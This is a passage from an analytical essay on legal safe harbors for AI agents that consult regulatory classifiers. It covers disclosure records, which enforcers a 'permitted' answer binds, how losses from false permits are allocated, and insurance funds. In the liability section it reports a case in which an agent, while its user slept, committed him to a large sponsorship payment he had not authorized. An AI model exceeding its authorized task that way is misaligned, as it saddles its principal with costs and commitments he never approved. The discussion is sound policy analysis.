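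The test for material facts can separate important changes from trivial ones. Someone uses the agent's log to write a new description of what it actually did, then submits that description to the stored model. If the answer is still "permitted", the drift did not matter. The agent can also check in advance by sending a new query whenever its plan or data change. According to HMRC, a British taxpayer who changes a plan may have to wait about 28 days for a new clearance, or around 12 weeks for one on value added tax. An agent can get a new answer almost immediately, so a strict rule about drift burdens its operator much less.

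The carelessness standard is again a reasonable compromise for penalties. In the example, it would protect the hotel until July 20, when a careful operator would have read the vendor's notice and had its agent ask again. It would not protect the hotel for the prices it set between then and August 10, because nobody had read the notice.

### What the record must contain

None of these tests works without good records. To claim protection, an operator should be able to produce or obtain:

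- **The description**, including every attachment, exactly as the agent sent it. A later summary is not enough, because the dispute may turn on a single phrase.
- **The answer** in full, with any conditions, warnings and explanation.
- **The model version**, with the instructions, settings and reference documents that the provider used.
- **The time** of the query, the answer and each later act, which shows whether the agent asked before it acted and which facts were available by then.
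- **The action log**, which shows what the agent actually did, including which data it used and when they changed.

The record should also link each factual statement in the description to the agent's source for it, such as the vendor's data sheet. Without this link, an honest mistake would be hard to tell from a fabrication.

The provider can keep the first four items, but the action log normally stays with the operator, who has a motive to edit it after a lawsuit begins. To guard against this, the operator could send the provider a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every day, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log and that does not reveal its contents. A match would prove only that nobody altered the log after the operator sent the fingerprint, so auditors would still need to check whether the original entries were true.

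### Whether full disclosure is possible or safe

The agent only has to disclose facts that could change the classifier's answer. Without this limit, an operator could object that no description is ever complete, because a lawyer can always find some detail about the hotel's pricing software, contracts, competitors or other matters that the agent left out. The agent will not always know which facts could change the answer, but the classifier can ask. For example, it could ask whether any part of the feed comes from non-public sources, and the hotel would then have no excuse for leaving this out.

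As a further safeguard, the IRS lets a taxpayer submit a short summary of the facts it considers controlling, along with the complete statement. If the IRS accepts the summary, it bases its ruling on those facts and ordinarily includes them in the ruling. Providers could copy this by having the classifier list the facts on which its answer depends. The agent could then check the list before acting, and a dispute would usually concern a few stated facts.

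An agent could also try to avoid the problem by sending all 3,000 pages of the vendor's documents. This should not count as disclosing an important fact on page 2,614 if the agent had reason to think the fact mattered. Models can overlook a fact even in a short description. Human readers also overlook facts, which is why the IRS requires a request to discuss the material facts in its attachments itself. But if the agent had no reason to single out the fact, the provider should bear some responsibility for missing it, since the provider accepted the documents.

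A more serious worry is that a complete description might reveal a business plan or the terms of a contract, and the provider might be the regulator. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati 2009) points out that a taxpayer who requests a ruling "red flags" a doubtful issue that the tax authority might otherwise never have noticed. The IRS also publishes its letter rulings after removing names and other identifying details, and taxpayers can ask it to delete more or to delay publication.

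O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator's AI system could store business information securely and never show it to human regulators, except perhaps if it became relevant to a later dispute. This would prevent officials from searching the queries for targets. It would not help an operator that fears such a dispute, but prosecutors could probably obtain a private classifier's log then too.

The agent can often describe a fact without revealing the secret. The hotel's agent would have to state that the feed contains rivals' unpublished bookings, but it would not have to send the bookings, the price of the feed or its own pricing formula. Occasionally the secret itself is the material fact, as when a product's legality depends on an undisclosed ingredient. The operator must then choose between keeping the secret and getting the protection. This seems fair as long as asking the classifier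 is voluntary, because an operator that keeps its secret is no worse off than without a safe harbor.

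## Whom a "permitted" answer binds

Suppose the hotel's agent described its data feed honestly and a federal agency's classifier answered "permitted". The hotel may still face opposition from parties that didn't give that answer, such as a state attorney general, the guests who overpaid, a booking site, or a travel company whose own agent refuses to deal with rule-breakers. No single doctrine makes the answer binding on all of them.

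### Other governments

In a criminal case, an agency's answer can bind the whole federal government, provided that the agency had the power to advise on the rule. The chemical company, for example, relied on regulations issued by the Army Corps of Engineers, but federal prosecutors brought the case. Civil protection is often narrower; a favorable opinion on foreign bribery binds only the Justice Department.

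Advice from another level of government does not support the criminal defense, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Collins* (1995) and *Mack* (1999). A local police officer had told a man named Elliott that growing small quantities of marijuana was legal in Alaska. The Ninth Circuit (1996) applied the same limit to him, reasoning that state and local officials cannot bind the federal government to a mistaken reading of federal law.

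Even a correct answer about state law may not protect someone from federal prosecution. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Schafer* (2010), two people grew marijuana in California, where state law allowed it for medical use. Local officers joined federal agents in searching the defendants' home and business. A federal grand jury later indicted the pair, and their reliance defense failed. A state that runs a classifier could at least promise that its officers will not help another government prosecute an act the classifier permitted.

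Permission from a foreign government is no safer to rely on. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law allowed the conduct they were being sued for in the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court let the antitrust claims proceed because British law did not require that conduct, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. By analogy, a "permitted" answer from one country's classifier would not excuse the hotel in another country, because the hotel could have chosen not to use the feed.

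### Private plaintiffs

Whether an agency's approval blocks private lawsuits depends on the statute. Under section 10 of the Portal-to-Portal Act, it does. The night clerks could sue the hotel for overtime themselves, but the hotel's defense would defeat their claim too.

American merger law works the opposite way. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, large companies must notify the federal competition agencies before they merge, but nothing the agencies do in response bars a later lawsuit. In 1988 the Federal Trade Commission approved a settlement that let the supermarket chain American Stores buy a rival. California sued the next day. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court could order the company to break up the merger under a provision that private plaintiffs can also use.

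If a safe harbor statute did not mention private claims, the hotel's guests would have a strong argument that they could still sue, because the agency had no obvious authority to give up their claims. The legislature should therefore state which claims a "permitted" answer blocks.

### Platforms and other agents

Online platforms can forbid what the law allows. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, a 2026 paper by Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, describes terms of service as private regulation. Many platforms' terms ban bots or automated access, and the head of product at the social network X has threatened to ban users who experiment with it. If a booking site's terms forbid AI agents, a government classifier's answer that the hotel's pricing is lawful does not require the site to let the agent in.

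Pattison and colleagues want platforms to disclose how they treat agents and to restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available. If legislators adopted this standard, a site could no longer exclude an agent just for being automated, but it could still exclude one that caused it real harm, even if the agent's conduct was lawful.

A platform could also run its own classifier. If that classifier answered "permitted" and the platform later sued over the act, the hotel could plead ordinary estoppel and would have a better chance of succeeding than it would against a government agency. The platform could probably still close the hotel's account if its terms let it do so for any reason.

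Other companies' agents may decline to do business with the hotel's agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a certification system could warn agents not to interact with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. Such a refusal can do as much harm as a fine, and it usually doesn't need a court's approval.

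### How scattered enforcers coordinate

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) use a mathematical model to show how law can work when only ordinary participants enforce it. They cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as examples.

In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, who pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save money by cheating one of them. There are no police, so a buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for a while. As an invented example, suppose each buyer pays $100 a month, honest service costs the seller $55 per buyer, and the seller values next month's money at 90% of this month's. Cheating one buyer saves $55. If only that buyer stays away the next month, the seller loses $45 in profit, worth about $41 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the loss is worth about $81 today, so cheating does not pay.

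In general, if *P* is the price, *c* the cost of honest service and *δ* the value today of a dollar next month, one boycotter is too few and two are enough when

*δP* / (1 + *δ*) < *c* < 2*δP* / (1 + 2*δ*).

In the example, this range is from about $47 to $64.

The second buyer therefore has to punish a wrong done to someone else, which requires knowing that a wrong occurred. This is hard because each buyer judges performance by its own needs, which others cannot see. A late delivery might ruin one buyer's plans and barely matter to the other. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It could be a merchants' guild, a group of village elders or a supreme court, and it needs no power to punish anyone. If both buyers boycott the seller for any conduct the institution classifies as wrongful, the seller can predict the boycott and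 will avoid that conduct.

A boycott also hurts the buyers, who go without a service they want. In the model, a buyer joins because the others would take a refusal as a sign that the buyer no longer supports the system. They would then stop expecting joint boycotts, and the seller would go back to cheating.

Participants can support a classifier even if they often think it is too lenient. Suppose the service is worth $150 to the buyer, and an undeterred seller would cheat the buyer one month in ten. Boycotting the seller for a month costs the buyer $35 on average. Preventing all the cheating would save the buyer $15 a month, which is worth about $135 today if the buyer discounts the future as the seller does. If the other buyer is sure to join in, the boycott is worthwhile as long as the institution condemns at least 26% of what this buyer considers cheating.

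### What the model requires of a classifier

Hadfield and Weingast derive several features of law from the model. The classifications must be public, because participants cannot coordinate on an answer they never see. They must be clear and come from a single authoritative source, or two buyers could consult the rules and reach different conclusions. They must be stable enough that a boycott today is evidence of what participants will punish tomorrow. They must also be general and impersonal, so that each participant can expect them to protect its interests, and the process must be open to participants' own evidence and arguments.

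A classifier that answers each agent privately fails the first requirement. If the hotel's agent gets a "permitted" answer that nobody else can see, a travel company's agent has no reason to take it into account. The provider could issue a signed certificate that other agents can check, containing the answer and the few facts it depends on. But the certificate would reveal something about the hotel's plans, so an operator that wants protection from other agents has to give up more secrecy than one worried only about the regulator.

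A public classifier would also help agents that are bad at guessing what others will punish. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a newcomer among AI agents discussing exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word, and answered "No response." to a newcomer that broke it. Newcomers given only a record of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a leading model. Newcomers with an added component for inferring rules did better, but they also copied irrelevant quirks. An agent that others shut out may never discover what it did wrong.

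### Protection and retroactive reclassification

Hadfield and Weingast do not discuss safe harbors, so what protection would mean in their model must be inferred. The model has no court to grant immunity, so protection can only mean that other participants do not punish an act the classifier permitted, even those who privately think the act was wrong.

If the buyers also boycott permitted conduct, the seller has less reason to comply. In the example, a joint boycott costs the seller $81. Suppose the buyers boycott permitted conduct one time in three. An honest seller then loses $27 on average, so cheating adds only $54 to its expected losses. Cheating saves it $55, so the seller would do better to cheat.

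Observers would also learn from the punishment. In *NormGym* (2026), a simulated world where a newcomer must work out a community's hidden norm, sanctions are direct evidence of what the community forbids, while compliant behavior only narrows the possibilities. One conspicuous boycott over a permitted act could therefore outweigh many quiet cases in which others respected the classifier's answer, and convince newcomers that nobody follows it.

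Retroactive reclassification probably has the same effect. Suppose the classifier permits the hotel's feed in June but changes its answer in September, and other agents then refuse to deal with the hotel because of its June prices. The hotel could not have avoided this by obeying the classifier. If the classifier instead reclassifies a "forbidden" act as permitted, an agent that gave up profitable business to boycott the act has lost that business for nothing, and may wait for others to boycott first next time.

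Changing an answer only for the future does much less damage, because everyone can adjust before the new answer applies. Punishing a hotel that lied about its feed does not undermine the system either, because the punishment does not depart from the shared classification.

### When every enforcer shares the same mistake

But if every enforcer follows one classifier, a false permit stops all of them from acting. If five enforcers each used a separate classifier with the error rates in the running example, and the errors were independent, almost no forbidden act would escape all five. If they shared one classifier, 5% of forbidden acts would.

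If the five judged separately, at least one of them would wrongly condemn a lawful act about 18% of the time, compared with 4% under the shared classifier. A single enforcer may also be too weak to deter anyone, as the lone boycotter was.

It seems best for enforcers to share a classifier but leave at least one body, normally a court, free to overrule it. The court should not defer to the classifier's answer, or it would repeat any mistake the classifier made. If the court finds an error, the provider can send the correction to every enforcer as quickly as the error spread.

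### When classifiers disagree

Two classifiers may give different answers because they apply different rules, such as a federal rule and a state rule. The agent then needs permission from both.

Knowing what to do is harder when two classifiers disagree about the same rule. Hadfield and Weingast leave open how a community settles on one institution among several. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI agent could tell which institution a group already followed. In a simulated farming community, chieftains announced which fruit to harvest, and the other agents obeyed one chieftain and criticized anyone who did not. An agent that tracked whose announcements predicted criticism acted acceptably at least 90% of the time, while an ordinary agent often failed to settle on the right fruit. When nobody obeyed the only chieftain, the tracking agent learned to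 ignore the announcements if the group was large enough. The ordinary agent often kept following them.

Among scattered enforcers, then, only the answer the others follow counts, so an agent gains nothing by citing a more lenient classifier that they ignore. Courts cannot use this test, because wide use does not give a private classifier legal authority. For each rule, a legislature should name the classifier whose answers count.

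Whoever licenses two classifiers for the same rule also has to decide what happens when they disagree. The table applies three possible policies to the running example's 1,000 plans, assuming both classifiers have the same error rates and make errors independently.

| Policy | Forbidden plans permitted (of 100) | Lawful plans blocked (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses one assigned classifier | 5 | 36 |
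| The agent may choose the more lenient answer | About 10 | About 1 |
| Both classifiers must permit the plan | Fewer than 1 | About 71 |

Letting agents choose the more lenient answer nearly doubles the number of false permits and rewards providers for leniency. Requiring two permits makes sense for acts that could do serious harm, but for ordinary pricing decisions it blocks a lot of lawful business.

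Assigning each operator a classifier in advance is probably the best default. If the operator's agent learns that another licensed classifier has forbidden the same plan, it should refer the conflict to the agency responsible for the rule and wait. But the agent should not have to look for disagreement, so an operator whose agent asked only its assigned classifier should keep its protection even if another would have answered "forbidden".

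## Who pays for a false permit

A safe harbor can excuse the hotel from liability for a false permit, but the guests still have a loss. Unless the hotel, the classifier provider, an insurer or a public fund compensates them, they bear it themselves.

To compare these possibilities, suppose each of the 1,000 plans in the running example would earn its operator $2,000, and each forbidden one would cost other people $100,000. These figures, also invented, fit acts such as leaking customers' records better than overcharging, where the operator keeps much of what the victims lose.

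If agents carried out all 1,000 plans, they would earn their operators $2 million and cause $10 million in harm. If they follow the classifier, they carry out 869 plans, earn about $1.7 million and cause $500,000 in harm. The expected harm is about $575 per plan, much less than the $2,000 each plan earns, so acting on a "permitted" answer is normally worthwhile even after counting the victims' losses. It stops being worthwhile once the risk that the act is forbidden rises above 2%.

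### Putting the loss where prevention is cheapest

A common principle in the economics of law is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea famous in 1970, and the economist Steven Shavell later modeled mathematically how liability rules affect the care people take.

Suppose the hotel could catch a bad data feed with a $20 check, while the provider would have to spend $1,000 to catch it. If the hotel has to pay for the harm, it will spend the $20. If the provider has to pay, it will either spend the $1,000 or do nothing and pay damages when something goes wrong.

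The principle aims to prevent harm, so it does not always lead to compensation, because the victim may be the one who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. It also fails if the party chosen to bear the loss has no money, because liability does not deter someone who could never pay.

### The agent and its developer

The agent can often take precautions most easily, since it writes the description and can query the classifier again with little effort. But it owns nothing, so if the law held only the agent liable, victims would get nothing, and neither the operator nor the agent's developer would have a legal reason to make it more careful. The agent's share of the loss therefore has to go to the operator or the developer.

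California's AB 316 already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets them offer evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity", so the hotel and the agent's developer can each argue that the other was at fault.

Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI* that the law does not settle how to divide the loss between the parties. Yao proposes using the interaction log to find where the agent left the task that its user had authorized. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organizers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying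 nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorized the agent to seek access to the event, but not to commit him to a large payment.

For agents that drift from their task, Yao draws on product liability and the doctrine of "frolic and detour", under which an employer is not liable for what an employee does while pursuing personal business. By analogy, the hotel would be liable for an agent that carried out the approved plan, while the developer might be liable for one that invented the phrase "published rates" or used the feed for a purpose nobody had requested. Yao also expects developers to build agents that check constraints, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps with the user and keep good logs.

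This is a sensible way to divide the loss between two companies, but experts could argue for months about when an agent began to drift, and victims should not have to wait for the outcome. The hotel could pay its guests first and then use the log to recover some of the money from the developer.

If the developer bore the whole loss in every case, operators would have little reason to give their agents clear instructions or accurate facts. If the developer bore none of it, the most it could lose when its agents described plans badly would be customers, and many customers would never notice the bad descriptions.

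### The operator

The operator decides whether to act. It also controls what its agent knows, how many acts the agent carries out, and whether anyone investigates a warning.

Suppose a manager learns something that raises the risk to 10%, even though the classifier has answered "permitted". The expected harm is now $10,000, and the act would earn only $2,000, so the operator should stop. But an operator with full immunity has no financial reason to stop, because it keeps the $2,000 if the act is lawful and pays nothing if it is not.

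If the operator bears every loss instead, the provider has no legal reason to fix its mistakes. Operators might still put some pressure on it by paying extra for a better classifier, since one that issued half as many false permits would save them nearly $290 per permitted act. But they would have to be able to measure accuracy and switch classifiers, and they may not be free to switch if a regulator assigned them one.

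Many operators also cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a small firm has $15,000 and faces the same 10% risk of causing $100,000 in harm. It can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment is $1,500, and it will go ahead to earn the $2,000. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance is one remedy, since an insurer that knew about the warning would charge about $10,000 to cover the act.

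Current American law tends to hold the operator liable first, though not because of any theory about who can prevent harm most cheaply. Judge Smith wrote the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, which concerned a shopping assistant that takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon argued that this made the assistant's autonomous actions Perplexity's. The court disagreed, at least on these facts, because Perplexity's servers never entered Amazon's computers.

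The judges were interpreting the word "accesses" and did not ask whether users or Perplexity could more easily have prevented unwanted visits. Perplexity seems more likely, since it designed the assistant. The judges also left open whether Perplexity might count as the one gaining entry if it exercised more control over the assistant. A classifier provider is even further from the act than Perplexity was, since it answers a question and does not direct the agent's clicks.

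In McCarthy's post on the ruling, Eric Goldman asked where the result leaves users. A footnote in the opinion lets Amazon keep regulating access through its terms of service, so a user who breaks them might still face a claim. Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what AI agent makers do to help their users, which could lead to high defense costs and inconsistent results.

### The classifier provider

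Only the provider can make the classifier more accurate. Halving the rate of false permits in the example would prevent $250,000 of harm for every 1,000 plans, so it would be worth up to $250 per query. The provider can also correct a mistake for every operator at once.

If the provider pays nothing for a false permit, it has no direct financial reason to make this investment, although it might lose customers if it gets a bad reputation. If it pays the full loss, operators have no reason to heed signs that a permit is wrong, just as under full immunity. Heavy liability could also make the provider answer "forbidden" too often.

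A large AI company that runs the classifier could pay for the harm from many false permits, but a start-up could perhaps pay for only one. A government agency has the money, but American courts rarely make agencies pay for wrong advice. If an agency runs the classifier, a legislature will probably have to expressly authorize compensation.

The closest thing to a precedent against a private provider is the Canadian chatbot case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website answered that a passenger could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt flew at full price, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference.

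In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated this as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found all five. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

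The hotel could bring the same kind of claim against a company that sold it a classifier. Damages in such a claim are meant to put the claimant where it would have been without the misstatement. An operator that earned $2,000 by acting on a false permit and then had to pay victims $100,000 could therefore claim $98,000, since it would not have earned the $2,000 if the classifier had correctly answered "forbidden".

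The analogy is limited because Air Canada wrote the rule that its chatbot got wrong, whereas a classifier interprets rules that somebody else wrote and that courts may read differently. A wrong answer about an unclear rule might not be negligent. Rivers also based the duty of care on the relationship between a company and a consumer, and a court might expect more caution from a hotel chain than from a consumer. The decision does not settle whether a provider can disclaim liability, because it came from a small-claims case in which Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them.

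The analogy hardly works for the guests. Moffatt asked the question, relied on the answer and suffered the loss. A guest never saw the classifier's answer, so did not rely on it and would need a different claim to hold the provider liable.

The hotel and the provider can agree in advance how to share losses between themselves. But providers usually write the contract and can use it to shift losses to their customers. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Such a contract may be fair between two large companies, but it should not reduce what either of them owes the guests, who never signed it.

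### The victim, and what jurors do with a machine's share of the blame

Hotel guests can do very little about a false permit. They could compare prices, but that would not help if every hotel in the city uses the same feed. If guests bear the whole loss, everyone who could have prevented it pays nothing.

Other victims can protect themselves, for instance by backing up their data. In most American states, a careless victim receives less compensation, in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. This gives victims a reason to take care, but they lose money if a jury overestimates their share.

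An experiment published in November 2026 suggests that AI may cause this. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidental harms involving AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned some rules about who pays, and a calculator showed how their percentages would translate into money.

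Excluding judgments that failed an attention check, 69 of 190 participants (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case, as did 97 of 389 individual judgments. Compensation depends on where that share of fault went once it could no longer be assigned to the system.

Three participants at first gave the same answer, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, but their answers then diverged.

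| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the system's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled up everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

A victim who lost $100,000 would be entitled to $90,000 under the top row and $75,000 under the bottom one. A few states still bar a victim who is even slightly at fault from recovering anything.

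In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the system (73%), the company did not take on all of the system's share. The rest went to the user alone in 31 judgments, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Many of these participants had only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, much as courts often do when one defendant cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted the cases in which the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase, and found 26 out of 95 (27%).

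The 27% figure is better evidence of a problem, because the 73% figure rests on the assumption that the company should absorb everything. One can defend that assumption by comparing the company to an employer, but it is a policy choice. The participants also worked alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and none of the cases involved a classifier. Still, the study gives legislators a good reason not to let juries decide who bears the machine's share.

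A statute could copy the rule for employees and add the agent's share of the fault to the operator's, and the classifier's share to the provider's. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for having to pay the victim's whole award.

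Nguyen and colleagues propose a different remedy, joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The victim could then collect the full award from any one of them. If the user in the bottom row of the table had no money and each defendant owed only its own share, the victim would receive $30,000 from the company. Under joint and several liability, the company would owe $75,000 and could try to recover the user's share later. The researchers acknowledge that the rule does not help when the blame has moved to the victim.

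The study suggests that jurors are unlikely to invent fault on a large scale to make a rich company pay for everyone, but it cannot rule out a moderate amount of such manipulation. In the last phase, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. When the results for the four tested rules were pooled, learning about the rules made an outcome favorable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, but the range of uncertainty for one rule reached almost 15 points.

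### When several parties could each prevent the harm

Under the least-cost principle, one party pays, but a false permit often has two or more causes that different parties control. Suppose the provider could halve false permits by spending $100 more per query, and operators could catch 40% of the rest by spending $20 on a check before each permitted act. The table shows the costs for 1,000 plans.

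| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Only the provider | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Only the operators | $17,000 | $300,000 | $317,000 |
| Both | $117,000 | $150,000 | $267,000 |

If only one party could be made to pay for a false permit, it would be the operators, and the total would be $317,000. The best result requires both the operators and the provider to act, but a provider that never pays has no reason to spend its $100,000.

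Splitting the loss equally does not solve this. With the operators already checking, the provider's improvement would prevent $150,000 of harm, but the provider would save only half, $75,000, which is less than the improvement costs.

Shavell's models suggest a better solution, which is to hold one party to a standard of care and let the other bear any remaining loss. Each party then acts as if the whole loss were its own. Suppose the provider must pay for false permits only if it failed to make the improvement. It will spend $100,000 to avoid a bill of $300,000. The operators know they will bear the remaining loss, so they will spend $17,000 on checks that save them $100,000.

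The weakness is that a court must know what standard to demand of the provider. If it sets the standard too low, the provider will meet it and do no more. A regulator can help by publishing limits on error rates and deadlines for correcting known mistakes. The operator is a good choice to bear the remaining loss, because only the operator can decide not to act, and a court would struggle to set a standard for how often an operator should act.

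Victims can claim against the operator without knowing any of this. The operator can then sue the provider for falling below the standard.

### Four rules for the operator

The table uses the money figures to show how different safe harbors affect an operator's decisions. It compares an ordinary permitted act, which has a 0.6% risk of being forbidden, with an act for which a red flag has raised the risk to 10%. It assumes that every forbidden act leads to a judgment and that the operator can pay.

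Under strict liability, the operator must pay no matter how careful it was. If it owes only the victims' $100,000 loss, its incentives are the same as under the third rule. The last row therefore uses the full $350,000 from the earlier hotel example, which includes tripled damages and a $50,000 penalty.

| Rule | Expected payment, ordinary act | Expected payment, red flag | What the operator does |
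|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | $0 | $0 | Acts in both cases |
| Immunity with a red-flag exception | $0 | $35,000 | Acts in the ordinary case, stops at the red flag |
| Relief from penalties, damages still owed | $575 | $10,000 | Acts in the ordinary case, stops at the red flag |
| Strict liability with all penalties | $2,014 | $35,000 | Stops in both cases |

Full immunity permits too much, but the full set of penalties makes an operator give up acts that would do far more good than harm, because the expected bill of $2,014 is slightly more than the $2,000 profit.

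The two middle rules lead to the same decisions here, but they differ in three ways. Under immunity with an exception, the victims of an ordinary false permit receive nothing. The exception also requires proof of a red flag, and a warning given in conversation leaves no record. Under the other rule, the operator owes damages regardless, so it has to consider everything it knows, including facts that no one could prove in court.

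The third difference is that an immune operator would go ahead with an act even if it earned less than the harm it was expected to cause other people, while an operator that owed damages would not. For example, an act that would earn only $300 is not worth an expected harm of $575. An AI agent might find thousands of such opportunities a day, so this difference could matter more for AI agents than for human managers.

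Keeping damages while removing penalties therefore looks like the best of the four, and it has a precedent in the EU's rule for AI sandboxes. But the table unrealistically assumes that every forbidden act leads to a judgment. If only one in ten did, the expected damages after a red flag would fall from $10,000 to $1,000, and the operator would go ahead. Keeping both damages and penalties, the full $350,000, would raise the expected payment to $3,500, enough to deter the operator.

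A combined rule handles both situations: the operator would always owe compensation, and would also owe penalties if it ignored a red flag or described the act dishonestly. Even if enforcement were rare, the threat of penalties would stop the acts that shouldn't happen. An honest operator with no warning would face only the $575 in compensation.

The main objection is that this still treats some honest operators harshly. Of 869 operators that each asked once and did what the classifier permitted, five would owe $100,000 because of someone else's mistake. That seems unfair, but insurance can remove most of the hardship without moving the loss to the victims.

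### New laws on developers' liability

The EU is about to make it easier to sue the companies that make AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law, extends the definition of a product to software. The rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to a European Parliament summary. Victims have to prove that a defective product harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

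The directive would not help the overcharged guests because, as ActuIA explains, it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A guest who nearly drowned after a classifier wrongly answered that a hotel pool needed no lifeguard would have a stronger claim. The provider could still argue that it sold information and that the hotel's decision caused the injury.

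The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility when many companies contribute to one system. Lawmakers disagree about whether to try again. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member as arguing that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house. The comparison suits physical injuries better than false permits, because a well-made charger should not explode, while even a good classifier will sometimes misjudge a difficult rule.

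In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. On that description, it suits cases where an agent departs from its task better than cases where a classifier gives a wrong answer. The hotel intended to use the feed, and its agent did what the hotel wanted. A law meant to cover false permits would have to mention wrong answers as well as unintended actions.

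### Insurance and compensation funds

In the example, a charge of $575 on each permitted act would raise $500,000, enough to compensate the victims of all five false permits. An honest operator would pay $575 instead of facing a small chance of owing $100,000, and would still keep $1,425 of its profit. The victims would be paid even if the operator that harmed them had gone bankrupt.

Nguyen and colleagues quote a 1944 opinion that supports spreading losses this way. In it, Justice Traynor of the Supreme Court of California argued that a manufacturer can insure against the injuries its products cause and pass the cost on to the public in its prices. A provider could likewise include the $575 in the price of a "permitted" answer.

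A private insurer can charge more to an operator that keeps poor records or often ignores warnings, so that operator still has a reason to improve. A public fund that charges every operator the same amount removes this incentive. It could also bring back the problem with full immunity, since an operator that has already paid its $575 loses nothing more by ignoring a red flag.

The fund should therefore pay victims regardless of fault, then recover the money from anyone who was at fault. An operator that hid a material fact or ignored a warning sign would have to repay the fund in full, as would a provider that knew about a mistake and didn't correct it. The fund could base each provider's contribution on how many false permits it had issued, though this would affect how cautiously providers' classifiers answered.

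A fund also needs a reserve for years with unusually many false permits. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, a reserve of $1 million, enough for ten false permits, would cover about 99% of batches of 1,000 plans. But a classifier tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose it usually makes none, but one batch in ten contains a mistake that gives 50 operators a false permit. The average is still five per batch, and the charge is still $575, but the fund would sometimes need $5 million immediately.

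Private insurers may refuse to cover that risk or exclude widespread errors from their policies. The government could lend the fund money after a bad year and recover it through later charges. It has a stronger reason to do so if its own agency ran the classifier, because the government's mistake would then have misled the operators and harmed the victims.

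## How liability and payment change what the classifier says

A provider that must pay when its classifier wrongly answers "permitted" can make the classifier more accurate or make it answer "forbidden" more often, which is much cheaper. The provider can usually choose how low the risk must be before the classifier answers "permitted", and it will presumably choose with its own income and legal bills in mind.

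### The provider's threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed act is forbidden, *G* the operator's gain from the act, and *H* the harm to other people if it is forbidden. Permitting the act does more good than harm if *pH* < *G*, or *p* < *G*/*H*. In the running example the gain is $2,000 and the harm is $100,000, so the classifier should permit any act that is less than 2% likely to be forbidden.

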